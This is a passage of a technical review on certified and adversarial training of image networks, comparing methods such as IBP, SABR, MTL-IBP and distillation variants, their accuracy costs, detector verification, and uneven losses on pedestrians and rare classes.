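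In the toy network from the first section, x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and the margin equals 2·x2 − 0.1. The true worst margin is 0.1, reached at x2 = 0.1, but the IBP bound is −0.1. With λ = 0.5, the small box has a radius of 0.05, so SABR moves the attacked point to x2 = 0.15. The box then covers x1 from 0.45 to 0.55 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.2, and the lower bound on the margin is 0. With λ = 0.25, the bound is 0.05. The smaller the box, the less training has to distort the weights to make the bound positive. But the SABR loss doesn't cover inputs outside the box, so the verifier has more left to prove after training.

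MTL-IBP bounds the whole set but gives the IBP loss less weight by mixing it with the attack loss:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

The method is adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. In the toy network, the loss is 0.644 under an attack that finds the true worst case and 0.744 under IBP, so α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.694.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced MTL-IBP and varied α, the weight on the IBP loss, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Certified accuracy changed less regularly and in some settings rose before falling, because with too little IBP the verifier cannot handle the network, and with too much the network makes too many mistakes. The best compromises had α between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255.

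This difference helps explain why accuracy falls so much more at the larger radius. Branch and bound is less effective at 8/255, so training has to rely more on tight intervals.

The exact form of the mixture seems to matter little. De Palma and colleagues also tried mixing the margins instead of the losses (CC-IBP) and mixing the logarithms of the losses. When they tuned these variants and SABR carefully, all performed similarly on Tiny ImageNet. They call such losses expressive, meaning that adjusting one number moves the loss continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss.

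The best mixture is not always the one closest to the true worst-case loss, even though training is meant to minimise that loss. A more accurate estimate of the worst case is therefore not a reliable way to recover accuracy. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst case on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per rival class. The networks with the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss had a training loss above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

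### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

CC-DIST and AD-CERT both use knowledge distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network. Here, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student but higher clean accuracy.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-DIST, which trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the numbers that the last layer turns into class scores. For each feature, the student has a value on the attacked image and an IBP interval for the whole perturbation set. CC-DIST shrinks the interval towards the attacked value and penalises the squared distance between the teacher's value and the farther end of the shrunken interval.

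Suppose the teacher's value is 2.0, the student's value on the attacked image is 1.8 and the IBP interval is [1, 4]. With α = 0.5, the shrunken interval is [1.4, 2.9]. Its upper end is farther from 2.0, so the penalty is (2.9 − 2.0)² = 0.81. The full training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a weighted sum of these penalties, so the student has to both resemble the teacher and keep its intervals narrow.

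De Palma trained each version six times, so this is one of the better-supported comparisons in the field. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.31 points either way. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, and certified accuracy did not change measurably.

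AD-CERT uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP

P_teacher(x) is the list of class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered image, and P_student(x_adv) is the student's list for the attacked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists match and grows as they become more different. The IBP term is the same as in MTL-IBP, but the attack term now compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the unaltered image instead of with the correct label.

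The change gives the student a finite target. Suppose the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". The divergence is smallest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The ordinary attack loss has no finite target because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

Their own ablation gives this idea some support. At 8/255, CC-IBP, which has no teacher, reached a certified accuracy of 34.80%. Adding a conventionally trained teacher to the AD-CERT loss gave 35.37%, and an adversarially trained one gave 35.85%. About half of the gain therefore did not require an adversarially trained teacher. But these differences are small, and in a separate test with three training runs per method, certified accuracy at this radius varied by up to 0.9 points for MTL-IBP.

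It is harder to say which of the two distillation methods is better. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same software with the same teacher, CC-DIST had a certified accuracy of 59.80% at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. De Palma, who developed CC-DIST, averaged 64.43% over six runs, which is much closer to the AD-CERT result. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap. CC-DIST's advantage in clean accuracy mostly persisted in the shared set-up, where it led by 1.8 points at 2/255 and by 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet, though the two methods were level at 8/255 over three runs. An engineer worried mainly about missed objects would have reason to prefer CC-DIST at small radii, even though fewer of its predictions could be certified.

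### What the proofs cost, compared with adversarial training

The teacher and the student share an architecture, so comparing them gives an estimate of the accuracy lost to provability alone. Melis and colleagues report these results for AD-CERT. They measured empirical robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
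|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 2/255, the student loses 9.46 points of accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy) and 4.02 points of accuracy under known attacks (empirical robust accuracy). At 8/255, it loses 19.86 and 5.30 points. In exchange, a verifier can prove that nearly two-thirds of the student's answers at 2/255 are correct and stable, compared with almost none of the teacher's.

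At 2/255, accuracy falls by 12.06 points from the conventional network to the AD-CERT student. Adversarial training accounts for 2.60 of those points and the step to a provable network for the other 9.46. At 8/255, the two steps lower accuracy by 17.72 and 19.86 points. A manufacturer who wanted protection against small perturbations but did not need proofs would therefore incur only about a fifth of the total loss at the smaller radius, and about half at the larger one.

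The share of the accuracy loss attributed to provability at 8/255 depends on the choice of teacher. Melis and colleagues chose a teacher with 73.55% clean accuracy because its student had slightly higher certified accuracy. Another adversarially trained network reached 78.95% clean accuracy and resisted attacks marginally better, and its student had 53.49% clean accuracy. Measured from that teacher, the loss from provability is 25.5 points.

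Another experiment suggests that the IBP term causes the accuracy loss. Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 students with the distillation term alone, by setting α to zero. At 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was 88.64%, practically the same as the teacher's, and it withstood slightly more attacks. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 77.08%. Imitating the teacher therefore reduces accuracy little or not at all, and accuracy falls when training also has to narrow the intervals.

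The "about 0" entries need some caution because they rest on only ten images per network. De Palma tested his own teachers on 500 images, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 1.2% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, in line with the smaller test. On Tiny ImageNet it was 17.4%, against 32.6% for the student. That teacher's clean accuracy was 47.18%, less than a point below the conventional network in the table at the start of this section. So at a very small radius, an adversarially trained network can sometimes be certified on a fair number of images with hardly any loss of clean accuracy.

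### How much of the progress comes from tuning

Each method in these tables has settings, such as α or λ, that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Varying them traces a curve, and each pair of accuracies is one point on it, chosen by the experimenters. Kaulen and colleagues compared the whole curves for IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, an older hybrid that tightens the final interval with linear bounds.

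They looked for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search is better on one accuracy measure without being worse on the other. Among the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 in the first table, CC-DIST and AD-CERT are on the front because each has the highest score on one measure. MTL-IBP is not, because AD-CERT beats it on both.

For every method and dataset, an optimiser tried 300 combinations of settings, in three runs of 100. It could vary the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius, the strength of the attack and each method's own trade-off parameter. After each network finished training, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the optimiser chose the combination expected to extend the front the most. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used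 fast incomplete verifiers to compute certified accuracy during the search. They then ran a complete verifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, on the networks along the front, skipping near-duplicates.

The table below compares the CTBENCH results with selected points from the new fronts. Each pair gives clean and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
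|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 → 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 → 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 → 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 → 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 → 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 → 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 → 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 → 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 → 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 → 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 → 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 → 39.75 / 30.67 |

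The older methods had been badly undertuned. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of certified accuracy, partly because later researchers had dropped the original IBP recipe's gradual shift of weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best IBP and CROWN-IBP networks needed this shift.

Tuning also changes which method looks best. With new settings, MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, 2.5 points above AD-CERT, at nearly the same clean accuracy. At 2/255, another SABR network on the front reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. It roughly matches CC-DIST but needs no teacher, and it has the smallest accuracy loss at this radius, 9.3 points. Nobody has yet tuned CC-DIST and AD-CERT with the same search, so they might improve too.

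At 8/255, better tuning brought little improvement. All four methods contributed to the combined front, and their certified accuracies were within about two percentage points of each other. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since the first IBP training. Mao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. In the earlier literature, the best method had about 8% fewer uncertified images than IBP, but the advantage shrank to 2.5% once they tuned both equally well.

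The methods also fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six certified networks on the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. All six failed to certify 452 of the digits, but there would have been practically no such digits if the networks had failed independently. Some images appear to be difficult for this whole family of methods, which would explain why new variants improve results so little at the larger radius.

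At 8/255, one network type outperforms the rest of the group. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, reaches 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ordinary ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet's 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy are far below those of the newer ReLU methods.

All these scores may also be too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images. Settings chosen this way suit those particular images, so the scores overstate how well the network would do on new ones. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge doing this, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study to keep their results comparable. Kaulen and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, choosing the settings on a validation set made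 up of a fifth of the training images. At 2/255, the resulting fronts were worse for every method, and at 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere.

They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Setting images aside can also leave fewer for training, which might explain part of the drop. Chance adds a smaller error, because the search trained each combination only once and a lucky run could put a network on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks three times, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, and they disregard differences smaller than that. The large gaps in the tables, between conventional and certified training or between 2/255 and 8/255, are much too big for either problem to explain, but the ranking of the newest methods is less secure.

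### From small photographs to vehicle cameras

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and a Tiny ImageNet image has 4,096. The street scenes on which Feifel and colleagues tested pedestrian detectors have about 2.1 million, 512 times as many as Tiny ImageNet. The standard network in these benchmarks has seven layers, with at most 128 filters in each convolutional layer. Kaulen and colleagues also tried versions with five and nine layers and one with twice as many filters. The wide version did very well, but networks of other sizes were also on the fronts, so results did not consistently improve with size.

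The largest images in this group of studies are 64 × 64 pixel versions of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The results at ε = 1/255 have improved considerably:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| MTL-IBP | 20.15% | 12.13% |
| CC-IBP, as retrained by De Palma | 26.41% | 13.56% |
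| CC-DIST | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Even the best of these networks mislabels more than seven in ten unaltered images. For comparison, De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on 57.70% of ImageNet images at 4/255, a radius four times as large. That result comes without proofs of robustness, but it shows that training against attacks has scaled much further than training for certificates.

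Computing time is already a constraint at this size. In the 2023 experiments on reduced ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues ran the complete verifier only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, because verifying networks with looser intervals would have taken too long. They suspect that smaller values of α would have given better results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train an AD-CERT network and 73 hours to verify it on the test set, using part of one data-centre graphics processor. An AD-CERT training step with eight attack steps takes about ten times as much computation as a conventional one.

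The accuracy loss at camera resolution is hard to predict from these results. De Palma compared CC-DIST students with their teachers on Tiny ImageNet and reduced ImageNet, using the same image size and radius for both. On clean images, the student was 3.4 points less accurate than its teacher on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 12.1 points less accurate on reduced ImageNet, which has 1,000. So the loss can more than triple when the task gets harder, even if the images get no larger. A pedestrian detector has far fewer classes to tell apart, which might make its task easier, but it also has to find people of very different sizes anywhere in the image.

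## Does the loss fall hardest on pedestrians and rare objects?

The loss probably falls hardest on objects that are rare or easily confused with something else, which may include many pedestrians. In image classifiers, training for robustness adds the most errors to classes that conventional networks already classify poorly, and theory predicts a further loss for classes with few examples. Most of this evidence comes from adversarial training. Nobody appears to have trained a pedestrian detector with IBP and published its recall.

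The closest work is on runway detection. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) showed how to pass intervals through the formula that scores a bounding box, and called certified training for detectors an open question. According to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), Nirala and Sarkar have since used IBP to train a runway detector, a modified YOLOv2 that works on crops of 128 × 128 pixels. *LipSSD* describes such methods as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets". Runways are the detector's only class, so its results cannot show how the accuracy loss would differ between cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

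### Why detectors are hard to certify

A proof for a detector has to cover each box's position as well as its contents. The usual measure of position is intersection over union (IoU), defined in the first section as the ratio of shared to combined area. Ordinary interval arithmetic handles this formula badly.

Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 10 high. The predicted box matches it on three sides, but its right edge can fall anywhere from 8 to 10, depending on how the image changes. The predicted box always lies inside the true one, so the IoU is between 0.8 and 1. Interval arithmetic starts from the shared area and the predicted area, which both range from 80 to 100, and treats the two ranges as independent. The combined area is 100 plus the predicted area minus the shared area, so its computed range is 80 to 120. Dividing the shared area by the combined area then gives an IoU between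 80/120 and 100/80, or 0.67 and 1.25, even though an IoU can't exceed 1. As in the toy network of the first section, the error comes from ignoring that two quantities depend on the same input.

Cohen and colleagues removed this error by noting that the IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position. The lowest value therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. They tested the method on about 40 runway images with a small network that outputs a single box. With noise of up to 0.0006 per pixel value, the share of boxes they could certify rose from 2.8% to 75.0%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise limit is about a thirteenth of the commonly used 2/255.

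Those results used CROWN, one of the tighter relaxations, to bound the edges. With IBP bounds, the method certified no boxes. The network had no certified training, so this result matches what happens with conventionally trained classifiers. It suggests that a detector would need certified training before IBP could prove anything useful about it.

Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, extended exact IoU bounds to versions of three detectors, SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. These networks start from a fixed set of reference boxes, called anchors, and predict how to shift and resize each one. Converting the predictions to pixel coordinates adds nonlinear steps, which loosen the bounds. *IoUCert* avoids this by translating the limits on the predicted corrections into constraints on the corners of the box. The highest and lowest IoU values must then occur among 169 candidate boxes.

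A small YOLOv3 runway detector was verified on 50 images of 128 × 128 pixels. It was stable on all 50 under brightness changes of up to 0.1, and on 40 under changes of up to 0.5. Verification took an average of 191 seconds per image at 0.1 and 593 seconds at 0.5. An SSD network with 11 million parameters was stable on 40 of 50 images at 0.1.

These results are less general than they may look. A brightness change affects all pixels together, while the perturbations in the classifier benchmarks can change each pixel independently. Brückner and colleagues also chose images on which the SSD and YOLOv3 detectors were already correct, so the tests do not measure recall.

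Their method also covers only one object per image because of how detectors remove duplicates. A detector usually produces several boxes for each pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose two people are walking side by side, and the overlap (IoU) of their boxes could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. If non-maximum suppression deletes boxes with an IoU above 0.4, the second person may or may not disappear from the output.

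The verifier also has to account for which box ranks first. If one box's score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could rank higher. Each additional box adds possible orders and deletions. Brückner and colleagues leave this problem to future work, so their proofs do not yet cover a group of pedestrians at a crossing.

### Median smoothing on a full-size detector

Randomized smoothing avoids these difficulties by treating the whole detector, including duplicate removal, as a black box. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) used a version called median smoothing to certify YOLOv3 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detector was not retrained, so this is not certified training, but it is the closest example of a full-size detector with both clean and certified scores.

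The method makes 2,000 copies of an image and adds random noise to each. A second network removes most of the noise, and the detector then runs on every copy. To match the boxes from different copies, Chiang and colleagues group them by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort them within each group. The final position of each box edge is its median over the 2,000 copies.

The guarantee covers altered images within a distance ε of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no such change can move the median outside these two percentiles of the original results:

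lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. For the left edge of a box, these are roughly the 150th and 1,850th of the 2,000 sorted values, with a small allowance for sampling error. The radius ε is tiny for a large image. A perturbation of size 0.36, spread evenly over a million pixel values, changes each by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step.

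If a noisy copy has no box for an object, the method gives the missing box infinite coordinates. If a pedestrian is the only object in their group and the detector finds them in 95% of the copies, both limits are finite and a certificate is possible. At 80%, the smoothed detector still reports the pedestrian, but the upper limit is infinite, so the method cannot rule out that the box disappears. At 40%, the median is infinite and the smoothed detector misses the pedestrian even in the unaltered image. Smoothing therefore removes objects that the detector finds only intermittently under noise, which are likely to include small or faint pedestrians.

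The following results are for the best version of smoothed YOLOv3, with the confidence threshold in the first column:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.93% | 20.87% | 29.73% | 11.44% |
| 0.4 | 81.72% | 29.23% | 21.29% | 14.36% |
| 0.2 | 71.90% | 34.22% | 15.11% | 15.02% |
| 0.1 | 60.31% | 37.85% | 10.14% | 14.71% |

At the lowest threshold, the smoothed detector finds about 379 of every 1,000 objects and certifies 147. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 raises ordinary recall by 3.6 points but slightly reduces certified recall.

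Average precision combines precision and recall over many thresholds into one score. Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's score on unaltered images by about a third, from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the smoothed detector's certified score was 4.2%. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but less accurate after it, and their certified scores were below 2%.

The certified figures probably understate how robust the smoothed detector is. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it, recall fell by only 1.1%. Certified precision is especially pessimistic because it counts every box that might appear under some permitted change. But the lower score on unaltered images doesn't depend on the proofs. Running a detector 2,000 times per image is also too slow for driving. The published scores don't separate classes, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for people than for other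 objects.

Later work has not filled this gap. Brückner and colleagues describe a recent probabilistic verifier that handles larger detectors, but say its certificates are unsound. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues wrote that certified defences for object detection were still at an early stage.

### A robust detector tested on street scenes

Lébé and colleagues trained a robust detector on pedestrians, but without certificates. They limited the Lipschitz constant of an SSD detector. This constant is the largest factor by which the network can enlarge a change in its input. If no layer can enlarge a change, the whole network cannot either. Their detector, LipSSD, applies such limits to the layers that extract features and assign classes, but not to the final layers that position the boxes. A variant called SLipSSD has looser limits.

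The scores below are mean average precision on unaltered images, which is the average precision of each class averaged over all classes.

| Dataset | Conventional SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (cars, cyclists and pedestrians) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| LARD (runways) | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |

The KITTI result is encouraging because LipSSD lost only 3 points on real street scenes and was far more robust than the conventional detector. Under an attack on the box positions with a distance of 1, LipSSD scored 70.4, compared with 27.5 for the conventional detector. At the 1024 × 1024 resolution used, a distance of 1 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by about a seventh of an 8-bit step.

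However, a mean over three classes can hide a large loss in one of them. The mean would drop by 3 points if each class lost 3, but also if cars and cyclists lost nothing and pedestrians lost 9. Even though SLipSSD's mean rose by 0.2, its score could have improved on cars and fallen on pedestrians. Lébé and colleagues do not report scores by class.

The loss was much larger on Pascal VOC, so it would be risky to assume that the KITTI result holds for another task. Adversarial training also lowered the conventional architecture's score on Pascal VOC, from 78.7 to 64.1. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on data like Pascal VOC. Their constrained networks also cannot start from weights pretrained on larger image collections, which may account for some of the loss.

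### Uneven losses in image classifiers

Per-class results are easier to find for classifiers. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares conventional training with adversarial training at 8/255, using the same network on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so rarity cannot explain the differences between classes. The table gives the error rate on unaltered images and the accuracy of the adversarially trained network under attack.

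| Class | Error, conventional | Error, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 33.6% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 53.0% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 59.2% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 65.7% |

The average error rate across all ten classes rose from 5.8% to 16.2%, but the rise was 23.5 points for cats and only 2.9 for ships. Cats also gained the least protection, since the network withstood the attack on only 17.3% of cat images. If a pedestrian class behaved like the cat class, it would lose the most accuracy and gain the least robustness.

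The error rate for cats roughly tripled, while the rate for cars more than tripled, so much of the larger increase for cats in percentage points comes from their higher starting error rate. But for safety, the number of additional mistakes matters more than the ratio. If training tripled every miss rate, a class at 2% would rise to 6%, while one at 10% would rise to 30%.

A class's initial error rate only partly explains its loss in accuracy. Deer and horses started within a point of each other, but deer ended with about twice as many errors. The loss also depends on the architecture, since with a wider network, adversarial training raised the error on cats by 14.6 points instead of 23.5, and dogs became the worst class. An engineer therefore could not reliably predict the loss for pedestrians from their current miss rate.

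Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found similar gaps between classes on several datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. The gaps already existed in conventional networks, and adversarial training tended to widen them. On CIFAR-10, different architectures performed poorly on much the same classes, and changing the optimiser or learning rate made little difference. They therefore attribute the pattern mainly to the images. They suggest that accuracy is low on cats and dogs because the two look alike, and warn that the weak class in a driving system could be "human".

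The same pattern appears in at least one kind of certified classifier. When Xu and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10, cats and dogs again had high error rates, while cars and ships had low ones. There seems to be no comparable published breakdown for networks trained with IBP. Such networks might well have larger gaps between classes, because tight intervals restrict how a network can combine features that two classes share, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian and a lamp post. This is a conjecture, but counting the errors in each class for existing CIFAR-10 networks would be enough to test it.

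Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a harder class should lose more accuracy. They consider a straight line drawn to separate two clouds of points, where the more spread-out cloud is the harder class. Training for robustness places the line as if an attacker had already pushed the clouds towards each other. This moves the line nearer to the spread-out cloud, so more of its points end up on the wrong side.

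In one illustration, the clouds are centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and have variances of 2 and 1. If an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.5, the error on the spread-out cloud rises from about 1.1% to 1.5%, while the error on the compact cloud, which is the easier class, falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. The effect is small here, but it can become very large when one class is also rare.

### Why a rare class can lose much more

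*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies two classes with equal spread but unequal numbers of examples. Its main example has 52 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four are strong, with a mean of +1 for the rare class and −1 for the common class. The other 48 are weak, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. The common class has e² (about 7.4) times as many examples as the rare one.

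The best conventional classifier combines all 52 features into a score with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is +4 for the rare class and −4 for the common class. It assigns an example to the rare class if the score is above a cutoff. For two such distributions with means of +m and −m, where the common class is R times as frequent, the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes is:

cutoff = ln(R) / 2m

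Here ln(R) is 2 and m is 4, so the cutoff is 0.25. It lies slightly towards the rare class because there would be more mistakes on the common class. Almost every example of either class is still on the correct side.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.75 can reverse the average of every weak feature, as in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The best robust classifier therefore ignores all 48 weak features. A score made from the four strong features has means of +2 and −2, and the attacker can move it by 1.5, which leaves means of +0.5 and −0.5. The best cutoff for these attacked scores is 2 / (2 × 0.5) = 2.

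On unaltered examples, however, the rare class has an average score of exactly 2, so half of its examples fall below the cutoff and the classifier assigns them to the common class. The table gives the error rates on unaltered examples.

| Classifier | Each class, equal numbers | Common class, 7.4 to 1 | Rare class, 7.4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| Robust | 2.3% | 0.003% | 50% |

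When the classes have equal numbers of examples, robustness lowers accuracy on each by about 2.3 points. When they are imbalanced, the common class loses almost no accuracy, but the error on the rare class rises to 50%. Overall accuracy is still 94%, because only 12% of the examples belong to the rare class. An engineer who looked only at the average would see a modest loss and might not notice how often the classifier misses the rare class.

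The error on the rare class depends strongly on how imbalanced the classes are. With the same features and attacker, it would be about 10% if the common class were twice as frequent as the rare one, and 84% if it were 20 times as frequent.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and normally distributed classes with the same covariance, the best robust classifier has a larger accuracy gap between classes than the best conventional one whenever one class is more common. The size of the effect in their example is less general because the attacker can make a large change to each feature, up to three-quarters of the strong features' mean. Imbalance also has a different effect when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more frequent than in a normal distribution.

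The theory also assumes that training minimises the true worst-case error, which IBP overestimates in deep networks. Looser bounds might have much the same effect as a stronger attacker and push the cutoff further towards the rare class, though nobody appears to have proved this for IBP.

Some of the loss in the example is easy to reverse. Moving the robust classifier's cutoff from 2 back to 0 would lower the error on the rare class from 50% to 2.3%, but raise the error on the common class from 0.003% to 2.3%. In a detector, this corresponds to accepting boxes with lower confidence. If the common class were background and the detector examined 10,000 background boxes per image, false alarms would rise from about one in every three images to about 230 per image. Changing the cutoff also would not restore the 48 weak features that the robust classifier discarded.

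The comparison with background may be the most relevant one for a detector. Pedestrians are common in city traffic, but in almost any image far more candidate boxes contain background than people. This makes pedestrians the rare class and biases training towards missing them. Detector training often includes corrections for this imbalance, but nobody has shown how well they work with certified training.

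### Small, distant and unusual road users

Distance makes a detection harder to certify because the same shift in pixels removes a larger share of a smaller box. Suppose a predicted box matches the true box, but the permitted changes could move each of its edges inwards by up to 2 pixels. In the worst case, a nearby pedestrian's box shrinks from 40 × 100 pixels to 36 × 96, giving an IoU of 0.86. A distant pedestrian's box shrinks from 8 × 20 to 4 × 16, and the IoU is 0.40, too low to count as a detection under the usual threshold of 0.5. Detectors such as SSD predict corrections relative to the size of an anchor, so the edges of small boxes may move by fewer pixels. That would reduce the difference but might not remove it.

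Cohen and colleagues observed a similar problem with runways. Their small detector was unstable under a very slight change in brightness when the aircraft was too far away, and the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34. Certified training, which they suggest as one remedy, could make distant detections more stable. But the example from Hu and colleagues suggests that if a network cannot reliably separate distant pedestrians from background anywhere in the perturbation set, training may reach its lowest total loss by treating more of them as background.

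Unusual road users, such as a person in a wheelchair or someone pushing a loaded cart, have few training examples and share features with more common objects. We can therefore expect recall for them to fall by more than the average, but the classifier results are too varied to say by how much. Recall might fall very little for an adult standing in clear view near the car.

Segmentation could provide useful evidence before certified detectors are ready. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so there are no boxes to match or duplicates to remove, and Lébé and colleagues note that researchers have already extended Lipschitz-based certificates to this task. Studies would need to report results separately for people and riders. If people cover 1% of the pixels in a street scene, a network could mislabel all of those pixels and lose only one point of overall pixel accuracy.

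To settle the question for detectors, researchers would need to train one architecture conventionally, adversarially and with certified training on the same street scenes. They could then compare recall for each class at several distances and box sizes, with pedestrians inside the car's stopping distance as a separate group. The comparison should allow each detector the same number of false alarms per image. If it used a fixed confidence threshold instead, a detector could appear to miss more people only because certified training had lowered all its scores.

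Measuring the loss for rare groups would also take many more examples than ordinary test sets are likely to contain. Suppose two detectors each miss about 10% of wheelchair users, and each is tested on a separate set of 100. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their miss rates would be about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take more than 1,700 wheelchair users per detector, although testing both detectors on the same images could lower that number.

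## Do robots and driving networks perform worse after such training?

Robots and driving networks performed worse after certified or adversarial training in most tests, with losses ranging from slight to complete. A small robot completed fewer test runs as its IBP guarantee became stricter, and it completed none with the strictest guarantee. Simulated cars left the road more often after adversarial training, mainly in seasons missing from the training data. A steering network lost little or no accuracy from certified training, but it was not tested by steering a car. Most of these networks choose a movement directly from sensor readings, and none of them detects pedestrians.

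The robot and simulator results come from closed-loop tests, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the network's next input. The network may correct some mistakes at the next reading, but others may take the vehicle into a situation that the network's training never covered. Accuracy on stored images misses this difference because it counts every mistake equally.

### A robot with a proven rule

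In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface along 541 rays. A small convolutional network turns each scan into one of seven commands: stay, three ways of driving forward (straight, left or right) and three ways of driving backward. The training set had 2,705 scans and the validation set had 570.
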